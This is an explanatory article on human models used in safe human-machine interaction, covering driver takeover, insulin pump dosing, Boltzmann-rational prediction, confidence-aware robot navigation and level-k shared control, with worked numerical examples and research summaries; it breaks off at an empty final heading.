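# Modelling human behaviour for safe interaction between people and AI systems

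## People and machines acting on the same system

Research on safe interaction between people and AI systems studies machines whose effects depend on what a person does. A car may steer and hold its speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road and can brake or turn the wheel at any moment. An insulin pump may adjust its doses every few minutes while its wearer, who has type 1 diabetes, eats, exercises and enters meal information into the pump. Engineers can fully specify the machine but not the person, so they use a human model, which is a description of how the person is likely to act, with or without probabilities.

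Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its software fails to react to a stopped lorry that comes into view 150 metres ahead. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop. If the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car travels 45 metres before it starts to slow, and it stops 30 metres short of the lorry. With the same car and software, a driver who looks up from a phone and brakes after 4 seconds has already travelled 120 metres, and hits the lorry at about 23 metres per second.

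Blood glucose is the concentration of sugar in the blood, which American doctors measure in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Insulin lowers it. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes little or no insulin, so the person has to get it from an outside source, such as a pump. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses 70 to 180 mg/dL as the target range. Glucose below 70 is called hypoglycaemia and can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. Hyperglycaemia, which is glucose above 180, damages organs such as the kidneys and heart over the years.

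Treatment combines a slow background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, with larger single doses called boluses, mostly at meals. *Artificial Pancreas*, a guide from the US government's diabetes institute, NIDDK, describes the automated version. A continuous glucose monitor, a tiny sensor under the skin, tracks glucose every few minutes. A program on the pump or a smartphone calculates how much insulin the body needs, and the pump delivers it. Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to count the carbohydrates in each meal and enter the number.

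A common rule for the meal bolus divides the carbohydrates by the amount that one unit of insulin covers, then adds a correction if glucose is off target. Suppose one unit covers 10 grams and also lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL. A wearer whose glucose is at its target of 120 mg/dL announces a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, and the pump delivers 6 units. If the wearer then leaves a third of the food, the 2 extra units lower glucose to near 60, even though the pump has worked correctly.

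Dong and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing glucose stays in range requires analysing the pump, the sensor, and the patient's metabolism and behaviour, as well as the controller's actions. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, make the same argument about AI systems in general, including chatbots. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the advice to put a bowl in the microwave is harmless or dangerous depending on which bowl the child picks. Similarly, an insulin pump that passes every test of the machine alone may still harm someone. Such tests can still expose a dangerous machine, and manufacturers have recalled insulin pumps over faults that had nothing to do with the wearer.

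### The control loop

Engineers describe the joint behaviour of person and machine with an equation that takes the situation at one moment and returns the situation at the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_H(t), u_M(t)) + w(t)

The state x(t) is a list of the quantities that matter at time t. For the car, these are the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it. For the pump, they are blood glucose, the insulin still at work in the body and the food still in the gut. The actions u_H(t) and u_M(t) are what the human and the machine do during the step, and the function f represents the physics or physiology that determines the next state. The disturbance w(t) covers whatever neither the human nor the machine chose, such as a gust of wind or the onset of an infection.

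The system has feedback because both actions depend on what has already happened. The pump's program calculates u_M(t) from its sensor readings and the wearer's entries. The wearer chooses u_H(t) based on hunger, habit and the number on the screen, which depends on earlier doses. Eating changes glucose directly, while a carbohydrate entry changes only the program's information. The entry may not match what the wearer eats, as with the unfinished meal.

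The person and the machine also affect each other through a slower feedback loop, as the person's beliefs and intentions change. Bajcsy and Fisac model these as an internal state that changes over time with the machine's actions and with what the person observes. A driver whose car has braked smoothly for every traffic queue since spring has different expectations by autumn and perhaps watches the road differently, so a model that fitted this driver in April may no longer fit.

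Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, use a continuous-time form of the equation in which the two contributions add up:

dx/dt = f(x) + g_H(x)·u_H + g_M(x)·u_M

Here f(x) describes how the system moves by itself, and g_H and g_M set how strongly the human and machine inputs affect it. A wrong model of the human can make the machine apply the wrong input. For example, if a bend requires 3 newton-metres of steering torque and the controller expects 1 from the driver, it adds 2. If the driver actually supplies 3, the total is 5 and the car cuts the corner. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues warn that help can come at the wrong time or be too strong when the model does not reflect how the person reasons.

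### Sharing, trading and coexisting

In shared control, a person and a machine influence the same system at the same time. For example, lane-keeping assistance applies a gentle torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. In traded control, they take turns. For example, a car drives itself through a traffic jam, then prompts the driver to take over when the jam clears. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, in work on undersea robots.

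People have used the term "shared control" loosely since then. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found no definition that holds across fields and proposed a strict one, under which both parties perceive and act together on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. This excludes warning systems, which act only on the person's perception, and the stability control of some aircraft, which no pilot could do unaided. The Safe-SCAD project has "shared control" in its name, but it is about trading control, because its purpose is to get a driver who is busy with something else ready to take the car back (Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*).

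The choice between shared and traded control matters for safety because they fail differently. Abbink and colleagues preferred traded control when the machine can recognise every situation that needs a human and give enough notice. They favoured shared control where conditions change quickly and without warning, because the person's hands stay on the controls. They expected shared control to reduce the lapses of attention and loss of skill seen with traded control, but conceded that solid evidence was lacking because researchers, including themselves, had mostly compared shared control with driving or steering by hand.

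A car and a pedestrian coexist without sharing or trading control. Each controls only its own movement, so each directly changes only its own part of the state. The same equation still applies, because safety depends on the distance between them and each reacts to the other. For example, a pedestrian who sees the car slow down may step off the kerb.

People usually describe automation in cars using six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which run from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The important division here is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, tells people that they are driving whenever such features are on, even with their feet off the pedals. From Level 3 upwards,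 the person is not driving while the automation is on, though a chart from SAE (2022) specifies that at Level 3 they must drive when the feature prompts them to. At Levels 4 and 5, the person in the front seat is a passenger and does not have to take over while the automation is on.

The levels assign roles and do not describe behaviour. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on, and who still has the role of driver while neglecting it. At Level 2, then, the driver should be watching the road but may not be. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that drivers find it very hard to stay attentive in automated vehicles, a difficulty that bears on the fatal crashes of Ford cars with the hands-free BlueCruise system. An engineer who assumes an always attentive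 driver in u_H is modelling the driver's assigned role rather than their behaviour.

### What the machine's software cannot observe

When a car drifts towards the next lane while a motorcycle is coming up in it, the driver may want to change lanes and not have seen the motorcycle. The driver may instead have seen it and be leaving room for a lorry that has strayed in from the other side, or may want to stay in lane but be falling asleep. The steering sensor may record the same signal in all three cases.

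What a person wants, what they perceive and what they will do are separate unknowns that call for different responses. A warning about the motorcycle helps a driver who has missed it but not one who is dodging the lorry, and firmly pushing the second driver back towards the lorry could cause a crash. Knowing exactly what drivers want and perceive would still not be enough to predict their actions, because two drivers who both want to stay in lane and both see the line can correct half a second apart. Bajcsy and Fisac's formalism also separates these unknowns. It represents beliefs and intentions as the person's internal state, with a separate rule that turns that state into actions, and the AI system has no direct access to the state or the rule.

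The pump's program has the same problem when the wearer has entered no carbohydrates by seven in the evening. They may be skipping dinner, may have forgotten to enter it, or may have left it out on purpose because they fear low blood sugar during the night.

Uncertainty about people also divides into epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that observations can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation that remains however many observations of the same kind one collects. Suppose the time a certain driver needs to take back control varies around a personal average with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and the driver's habits stay the same. After n independent takeovers, the standard error of the estimated average is 0.8/√n, so this epistemic part falls from 0.4 seconds after 4 takeovers to 0.08 after 100. The standard deviation of a forecast for the next takeover is 0.8·√(1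 + 1/n), which falls only from 0.89 to 0.80 seconds because the driver's own variability remains. Designers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by observing longer or asking the person, but they have to leave a margin for aleatoric uncertainty.

How much of a driver's behaviour appears random depends on the sensors. A camera trained on the driver's eyes might reveal that slow takeovers follow glances at a phone, which would make some of the apparent randomness predictable. A shrinking spread does not prove that the model is right, however. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues assign probabilities to a fixed bank of candidate behaviours and update them as the person acts, and they point out that the method cannot identify behaviour outside the bank. If a driver had a seizure and the bank contained no such behaviour, this kind of estimator would still divide its probability among the candidates it has.

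### Requirements, warnings and guarantees

A safety requirement is a condition that the state must satisfy over a specified period. Bajcsy and Fisac express it as a failure set, the situations that the system must never enter. They reserve it for critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, and treat ordinary preferences as goals that a system may trade off. For the car, the failure set could be every state in which it touches another road user. For the pump, Dong and colleagues require glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL at every moment. This is stricter than medical practice, where a common target is to spend more than 70% of the time in that range and less than 4% below 70 mg/dL. The same glucose readings can therefore fail one requirement and meet the other.

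An AI system can check only what it has access to, so Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish true failures from those the system infers. A car can detect a collision, but an insulin pump relies on a sensor reading that may differ from the actual blood glucose level.

A safety violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a car that accelerates towards stationary traffic. It does not collide at once, but after a few moments braking can no longer prevent a collision. Safety methods therefore consider future states as well as the current one. Predicting future states or actions does not change the outcome by itself. A warning can change it, but only through the person's action, u_H, if the person notices and responds. In Safe-SCAD, a neural network predicts how the driver will take over, including how quickly, and a separate controller uses those predictions to decide when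 to warn the driver with lights, sounds or vibrations.

An intervention changes the machine's own action u_M. NIDDK describes two forms in insulin pumps. A threshold-suspend system stops delivery once glucose has dropped to a set level, while a predictive-suspend system predicts glucose levels and stops delivery before they get too low. Stopping early matters because a pump cannot remove insulin that is already in the body. Neither system depends on the wearer waking up, which is a large advantage at night.

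A guarantee is a proof that the requirement will hold as long as certain assumptions do. With S for the set of safe states, a worst-case guarantee has this form:

if x(0) lies in a given starting set, then x(t) is in S at every t, for every allowed u_H and every allowed w

Under a probabilistic guarantee, x(t) stays in S up to some time T with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated risk, provided that the person's behaviour follows the assumed statistical pattern.

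Dong and colleagues prove that their monitoring program is sound, meaning that when its worst-case score is positive, every value inside the forecast band meets the requirement. The proof covers only the forecast values, and the wearer's actual glucose can still fall outside the band. For example, the band for the next half hour might run from 80 to 140 mg/dL, with a positive score. If the wearer then runs for a bus, which the forecast did not account for, and glucose falls to 62, the theorem is still true.

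Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem gives a worst-case guarantee only for human actions within a bound that the designers set. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a range of possible bounds, the loosest of which admits everything a person could physically do. A car built to that standard has to be prepared for every pedestrian on the pavement to leap in front of it, so it can only drive through a town very slowly. Tighter bounds rule out reckless or improbable acts and let the car move at a useful speed. However, if the bound assumes that a driver responds within two seconds, the proof does not cover a driver who has fallen asleep.

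## Treating people as imperfect decision-makers

A bound on human actions sorts them into those a machine must prepare for and those it may ignore. A noisy-rational model instead gives every action a probability. Better actions are more probable, but mistakes remain possible. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the usual version the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards:

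P(a | x) = exp(β·Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, a′))

Here P(a | x) is the probability that the person takes action a in state x. The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person and makes the probabilities add up to 1, so people often shorten the formula to P(a | x) ∝ exp(βQ(x, a)). Physicists call this expression the Boltzmann distribution, and many engineers call the model "Boltzmann-rational".

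Q(x, a) is the value of the action to the person, meaning how well things will go for them if they take it now and choose well afterwards. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly they favour better actions. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give a simple Q for someone walking to a known place. It is minus the length of the next step, minus the straight-line distance that then remains. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and the person can take a 1-metre step in one of four directions. A step towards the goal has value −5, a step to either side about −6.1 and a step away −7. The model then gives these probabilities:

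| β | Towards the goal | To each side | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 23% | 15% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.005% |

At β = 0, the person ignores the goal and chooses at random. As β → ∞, the probability of the best action approaches 1. The value of β means little without the units of Q because, as Pitis points out, choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the values. If an engineer switches the walker's distances from metres to centimetres, β must change from 5 to 0.05 to keep the forecasts the same.

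### Where the formula comes from

The exponential follows from two assumptions. One is that better actions are always more probable. The other is that how much more probable one action is than another depends only on the difference between their values, whatever else is on offer. This means that P(a)/P(b) = ψ(Q(a) − Q(b)) for some increasing function ψ. With three actions, multiplying P(a)/P(b) by P(b)/P(c) has to give P(a)/P(c), so

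ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the formula. Pitis traces this argument to Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice and notes that it needs at least three actions. With only two, many other functions would also work.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula by assuming that a person settles for "good enough". If we know only that the person's average result falls short of the best by a certain amount, the most spread-out (maximum-entropy) distribution over their choices is the Boltzmann distribution. β falls as the tolerated shortfall grows.

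Neither derivation shows that people behave this way, and the assumption about "whatever else is on offer" fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose a pedestrian can walk round a puddle on the left or the right, and both are equally good. If the designer lists ten slightly different paths on the left and one on the right, the model gives a probability of 10/11 (91%) that the pedestrian goes left. Pitis describes a remedy from economics, the nested logit model, which groups similar options and predicts both which group a person chooses and which option within it.

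### Inferring goals and β from behaviour

A robot rarely knows where a person is going or which β fits them. It can start with a probability for each combination of goal g and coefficient β, then update them all after each action with Bayes' rule:

new b(g, β) ∝ P(a | x; g, β) · old b(g, β)

Each combination of goal and β gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted what the person did. Inferring β along with the goal can greatly change the result. Suppose the walker may be heading for a door 5 metres to the east or one 5 metres to the north, and takes a step west. If the software fixes β at 5 and starts with equal probabilities for the two doors, it gives the north door a probability of 99%, because a sideways step is a smaller mistake than a backward one. If it also starts with equal probabilities for β = 5 and β = 0.5, the north door gets only 61%, and the probability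 that β is 0.5 rises to 99%. The walker may well be going somewhere else, and only the second calculation leaves much doubt about the north door.

The effect on a robot's movements is easiest to see with one goal and two actions. A robot is about to pass a person in a corridor. Walking straight on has value 1 for the person, and stepping 0.6 metres towards the robot's side has value 0. The coefficient is either 5 or 0.5, with a prior probability of 0.90 on 5. The probability of the sidestep is 1/(1 + e⁵) = 0.0067 if β is 5 and 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.378 if β is 0.5. The person then steps aside, and the probability that β is 5 becomes

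(0.90 × 0.0067) / (0.90 × 0.0067 + 0.10 × 0.378) ≈ 0.14

Before the sidestep, the forecast probability of a sidestep was 4.4%, the denominator of this fraction. The probability of another is now 0.14 × 0.0067 + 0.86 × 0.378, or about 33%. Suppose the robot may use a strip of floor only if the person has less than a 5% chance of stepping into it. Before the sidestep, the robot could pass through the 0.6-metre strip beside the person, but now it has to stay at least 0.6 metres further away. The forecast takes nine consecutive straight steps to fall back below 5%, because each one multiplies the odds on β = 5 by only 1.6, while the sidestep divided them by 56.

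This calculation assumes that β never changes, so the estimate of β is slow to shift after a long record of good behaviour. If the person had first taken 20 straight steps, the probability of β = 5 would still be above 99.9% after the sidestep, and the predicted probability of another sidestep would be only 0.7%. It would take three sidesteps in a row to bring the probability of β = 5 below one half.

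A hidden Markov model solves this problem by treating β, and the goal too if necessary, as a hidden state that can change between observations. Suppose β has a 5% chance of switching to its other value at each step. Before each new observation, the software replaces the probability p of β = 5 with 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p). If the person keeps walking straight, p settles at about 0.88, and one sidestep lowers it to 0.11. The drawback is that the predicted probability of a sidestep settles at 5.2% even for a person who never makes one, so a robot with a 5% limit would always keep the wider distance. A lower switching rate would let the robot come closer but slow its reaction to a real change.

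### Confidence-aware prediction

Fisac and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a working method, which later authors call confidence-aware prediction. Their main idea was to treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model. Earlier work had mostly treated β as a fact about the person, but a person who looks irrational may be stepping around something the robot has not detected.

Their example was a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The software keeps probabilities for about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and lets them drift slowly back towards equality, as in a hidden Markov model. It uses the Boltzmann formula to predict where the person might be at each future moment. The predictions form a narrow path to the goal when β is probably high and spread across the room when it is probably low.

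The planner rejects any point on a route where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%. A real quadcopter does not follow its plan exactly, so Fisac and colleagues added FaSTrack, an earlier method that computes in advance how far the craft can stray from the plan, given a limit on disturbances such as wind. The planner then treats the quadcopter as if it filled a box of that size around each planned position. The guarantee about how far the quadcopter strays covers the worst case within that limit, while the guarantee about the person is probabilistic and depends on the human model.

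The planner can also underestimate collision risk, because it uses the highest risk at any single moment instead of the risk of the whole route, which would take too long to calculate. If a route had a 0.9% risk at each of five moments, and those risks did not overlap, the total would be 4.5%, yet the planner would accept the route under its 1% limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that constant replanning reduces the danger, since the quadcopter can leave a route when its risk rises. That works only if the quadcopter has time to get out of the way.

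To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferred β with a fixed low value (0.05) and a fixed high value (10):

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well.
- When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to arrive.
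- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unlisted one, all three kept similar distances, but the version with inferred β finished several seconds faster.

The results support adapting β over fixing it at either extreme. They provide little evidence about how people and robots affect each other, because a recorded walker cannot react. The method also assumes that the person ignores the robot, unlike models such as level-k reasoning, in which each party anticipates the other.

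The early systems were slow because they went through every position a person might occupy. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) replaced this exhaustive calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers, or "particles". Each particle has a goal and a β sampled from the current probabilities, and moves at random according to the Boltzmann formula. A graphics processor (GPU) moves them all in parallel. Predicting one person ten steps ahead took 0.008 seconds. The reported 300-fold speed-up is relative to a plain Python version on an ordinary processor, which took 2.5 seconds. Compiled code on the ordinary processor took 0.23 seconds, so the speed-up over that version was about 30-fold.

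Lu and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot among real people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 possible goals, the software made 11 predictions a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, eight goals and a faster planner, it made 45 predictions a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. The planners penalised positions where the chance of a collision was 10% or more, which is much looser than the 1% limit used in 2018.

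At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by giving fast movements almost no probability when the camera showed that a person was standing still. This let the robot through, but the forecast now almost rules out a standing person suddenly starting to run. There were some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also saw people change their behaviour in response to the robot, which the model does not represent.

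### People who do not fit the model

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) simulates a pedestrian walking to a goal that is not on the robot's list, midway between two that are. A Bayesian predictor assigned too little probability to the space straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The paper's own predictor uses probabilities only to discard unlikely actions and treats the rest as equally possible. Walking straight on was likely enough to be kept, so the robot steered around the person. However, the Bayesian predictor used a fixed amount of noise around each goal, so the simulation is evidence against fixed confidence but does not show that inferring β would have failed.

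Inferring β takes time, though. In another calculation, Bansal and colleagues started with a 90% probability that a walker was moving at random, when the walker was actually heading straight. Reaching 90% confidence that the walker was heading straight took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on how informative the walker's movements were. At 1 metre per second, the walker covers 3 to 11 metres in that time. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a general tool that computes the best and worst learning times before deployment.

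The Boltzmann formula can describe people who make mistakes at random, but not someone who reliably makes the same mistake because of a false belief. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that the car brakes automatically for stationary vehicles, and so fails to brake for a stopped lorry in 95% of cases. Software with an accurate model of the car gives braking the higher value, so at any positive β it predicts that the driver will probably brake. Its closest prediction comes at β = 0, which gives only a 50% chance of not braking.

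Calculating Q from what the person believes fixes this. Not braking is then the better action given the driver's beliefs, so a high β fits well. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) takes this approach to false beliefs caused by forgetting. A simulated person in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object, remember it and then turn towards the matching one. At every step, each sighting has a probability θ of being forgotten. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the person looks once and goes straight to the right place. At θ = 0.4 they look for longer, at θ = 0.7 they go back to check, and at θ = 1 they skip the object and guess.

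The software inferred θ from these patterns using only outside observation. After 45 steps, its average error had fallen by 90%. An assistant that used the estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful people which way to go. A low β could not have guided that choice because it does not distinguish forgetting from carelessness. But Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated people, and gave the software the correct rules of the maze and the correct type of memory failure. Software assisting a real driver would not be given a list of the driver's misconceptions.

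Someone may also behave normally and then suddenly change goals, as when a cook abandons one recipe for another. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, simulated a person and a robot cooking together, with 30 recipes and all 870 possible switches between two of them. A hidden Markov filter updated its probabilities gradually and was slow to recognise the new recipe. Their own method looks for a switch directly, by checking whether any set of recent actions it has kept still fits a known way of making some dish. If none does, it infers that the goal has changed and identifies which earlier steps are still useful. It found the new goal sooner than the filter did and wasted fewer steps.

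The comparison does not isolate the change detector, because Ghose and colleagues' robot also chose actions that would lead the person to reveal the new goal. It needed 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable in a kitchen but too slow on a road. Both methods also need a list of goals, so they have the same weakness as a fixed bank of behaviours when a driver has a seizure. A method that infers β would at least widen its forecast, but only after the car had begun to drift, so the safety margin for the first second has to be in place beforehand.

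### How much harm a wrong model does

Much of the research on wrong human models concerns reward inference, which means inferring what people want. This also matters for prediction, because a machine that is wrong about a person's goal will mispredict what they do in the next situation. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Treating a biased person as noisy-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. A machine using the noisy-rational model infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to them as the larger one.

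Modelling the right type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the model got the bias's strength wrong. Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make it easier to infer what people want, if the software models it correctly. In a simulated motorway merge, far-sighted drivers behaved alike whether they cared a lot or a little about speed. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they cared little, so the software could infer their preference from their actions.

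How accurate a model has to be is a separate matter, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined mathematically. They proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness assumption that excludes such cases, they proved a reassuring bound:

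expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

The model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c comes from the smoothness assumption, and the bound is weak when c is small. Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing a Moon-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to how these people played. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding, because modelling a strongly biased person as noisily rational is more than a small error.

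A model can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that misses this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot treats the person's choice as the worst one available and infers nearly the opposite of what they want. Similarly, software that does not account for a lorry blocking the next lane may infer that a driver likes following too closely.

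### The case for a simple model

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's preferences and values accurately requires richer models of their limits. For predicting movement, though, there is a reasonable case for keeping the simple model and watching for signs that it is failing. Software can update its one number, β, many times a second from very little data. Fisac and colleagues warn that a robot refining a more detailed model during use may overfit, fitting the few movements it has observed but predicting the next ones badly. When the simple model fails, β falls, the predictions spread out and the robot leaves more room, which is better than acting confidently on a detailed explanation that is wrong.

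The defence works only if the failure shows up in time. A pedestrian bound for an unlisted shop directly beyond a listed bus stop looks perfectly rational until they walk past the stop. β stays high until then, so the forecast is wrong just when the pedestrian fails to stop. With several people in a small space, low β can also spread the predictions so widely that no path looks safe and the robot stops.

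Some systems cannot respond cautiously to a low β by giving the person more room. A low β means that the person's actions do not match the model's values, which can happen because of a goal missing from the model, a hidden obstacle, a false belief or real carelessness. In all of these cases, it helps for a quadcopter to fly further from the person, but an insulin pump has no equivalent response. If the wearer's carbohydrate entries stop matching their glucose readings, a low β would make the program trust the entries less, but it would not show whether the wearer is eating more than they enter and needs more insulin, or is eating less and needs less.

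## Models of strategic people and forecasts learned from data

A wearer's carbohydrate entries can also stop matching their meals because the wearer is reasoning about the pump. Suppose someone thinks their pump gives too little insulin and enters 80 grams for a 60-gram meal. At one unit per 10 grams, they get 8 units instead of 6. If the program learns from the glucose readings to cut this wearer's entries by a quarter, the dose goes back to 6 units. The wearer may then notice the smaller dose and start entering 107 grams to get about 8 units again. A model fitted to one stage gives wrong forecasts at the next, because the wearer's entries depend on what they expect the program to do.

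### Equilibrium and levels of reasoning

Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in which each is the best response to the other. Neither party can then do better by changing its own policy alone. For example, a person and a robot push a trolley together, and a total push of 60 newtons would be ideal. Both want to minimise the squared shortfall from 60 plus the squares of the two pushes. The best response is then to supply half of whatever the other leaves:

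person = (60 − robot)/2, robot = (60 − person)/2

Both equations hold only when the person and the robot each push with 20 newtons. To push with 20 newtons from the start, the person has to know what the robot is trying to do and expect it to respond in the same way.

Level-k models assume that people do less reasoning than equilibrium models do. An agent at the lowest level ignores the other agent, and an agent at each higher level responds to one at the level below. A person who ignores the robot pushes with 30 newtons, and the robot's best response is 15. A person who expects 15 from the robot pushes with 22.5, and the robot's best response to that is 18.75. A person who expects 18.75 pushes with 20.6. With enough steps the two pushes approach the equilibrium, but a real person may stop after one or two.

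Reasoning only a few levels deep about other drivers can be dangerous. *CHARMS* (2025) models each driver as assuming that the others reason one level lower, on the grounds that people tend to be overconfident. In a hypothetical merge, a level-0 driver holds their speed, a level-1 driver gives way to them, and a level-2 driver expects others to give way and pulls out. If two level-2 drivers meet, both pull out. This never happens in an equilibrium where one driver goes and the other waits, because each correctly predicts what the other will do.

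Experimental evidence suggests that people take only a few steps of strategic reasoning. In a game devised by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for an amount of money between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is level 0, asking for 19 is level 1, and so on. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), the equilibrium puts most of its probability on levels 3 to 5, but the college students who played were best described as a mix of levels 0 to 3 and people choosing at random. These results are weak evidence about which levels to expect in a car, because a driver who uses the same lane-keeping system every day has far more chance to learn how it responds than a student in such a game has to learn how an opponent plays.

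### Estimating a person's level during shared control

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues used level-k reasoning to build their bank of candidate behaviours. Before the person and the robot start working together, software computes the best policy for a person who ignores the robot, then the robot's best response to that policy, then the person's best response to that robot, and so on until it has five human policies and a matching robot policy for each. At each step, a small neural network estimates the total future cost from any state, including distance from the target and both parties' effort. The software adjusts the network until its estimates match the costs that follow in simulation. It also computes an equilibrium pair of policies, which represents unlimited reasoning.

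Once the interaction begins, the software works in intervals of 0.06 or 0.1 seconds. For each interval, it simulates how the system would have moved under each candidate policy, given the state measured at the start and the action the robot applied. The residual ρⱼ is the distance between the motion predicted by candidate j and the observed motion, added up over the interval. This method needs no sensor to measure the person's force directly, but sensor noise and errors in the model of the machine also affect the residuals.

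The software then adds each new residual to a running total:

new Rⱼ = λ · old Rⱼ + ρⱼ

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.9 and intervals of 0.06 seconds, a residual counts for only about a third of its original size after 0.6 seconds, so recent behaviour dominates. At λ = 1, the software forgets nothing. The totals determine the probability of each candidate:

P(j) = exp(−κRⱼ) / Σ exp(−κRᵢ)

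This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, but κ sets how strongly the software favours the best-fitting candidate and is unrelated to the person's rationality. With κ = 1.2 and two candidates whose totals are 0.5 and 2.0, the probabilities are 86% and 14%.

Finally, the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each candidate by its probability. In the version that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested, an exact formula gives this action, and it uses only the average human action from the distribution. If the trolley software assigns a probability of 86% to the person pushing with 30 newtons and 14% to 22.5 newtons, the average is about 29 newtons and the robot pushes with 15.5. The average can mislead when the candidates differ in kind, such as when a driver is equally likely to steer left or right around an obstacle and the average is to drive straight into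 it.

All the tests were simulations. In the first, the person and robot had to bring a standard nonlinear system to rest. Three types of simulated person each drew a level from the bank at random at every interval, with fixed probabilities. Over 8 seconds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated distributions fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042. The second test, with a two-jointed robot arm, was harder. One type of person used level 3 in 83% of intervals, but after a minute the estimate for that level was only 36%, though still the highest of the five.

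Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared their robot with two others that used the same probabilities. One applied the stored response to the most likely level, and the other applied an average of all the stored responses, weighted by probability. In the first test, the new method's accumulated cost was 40% lower than the first baseline's and 28% lower than the second's. Much of this reduction came from the robot doing far less, while the simulated person's effort rose by 4% and 8%. That would be a drawback in a device meant to help someone with weak arms. The second baseline also used the whole distribution, so its higher cost must have another cause, probably the stored responses themselves. On the robot arm, the baselines' costs were tens of thousands of times higher than the new method's, which suggests that the stored responses suited that task very badly.

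Both tests used λ = 1, and the simulated people never changed their distribution, so the tests do not show how well the method follows someone who does. They also assumed that the robot knew the person's goal and measured the state without error. The simulated people came from the bank, so the tests do not show how the method handles behaviour outside it. Under the formula, if neither of two candidates fits and their totals are 40 and 41.5, the probabilities are still 86% and 14%, because they depend only on the difference between the totals. The size of the smallest residual would show that neither fits, but the robot's response does not use it.

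### Forecasters trained on recordings

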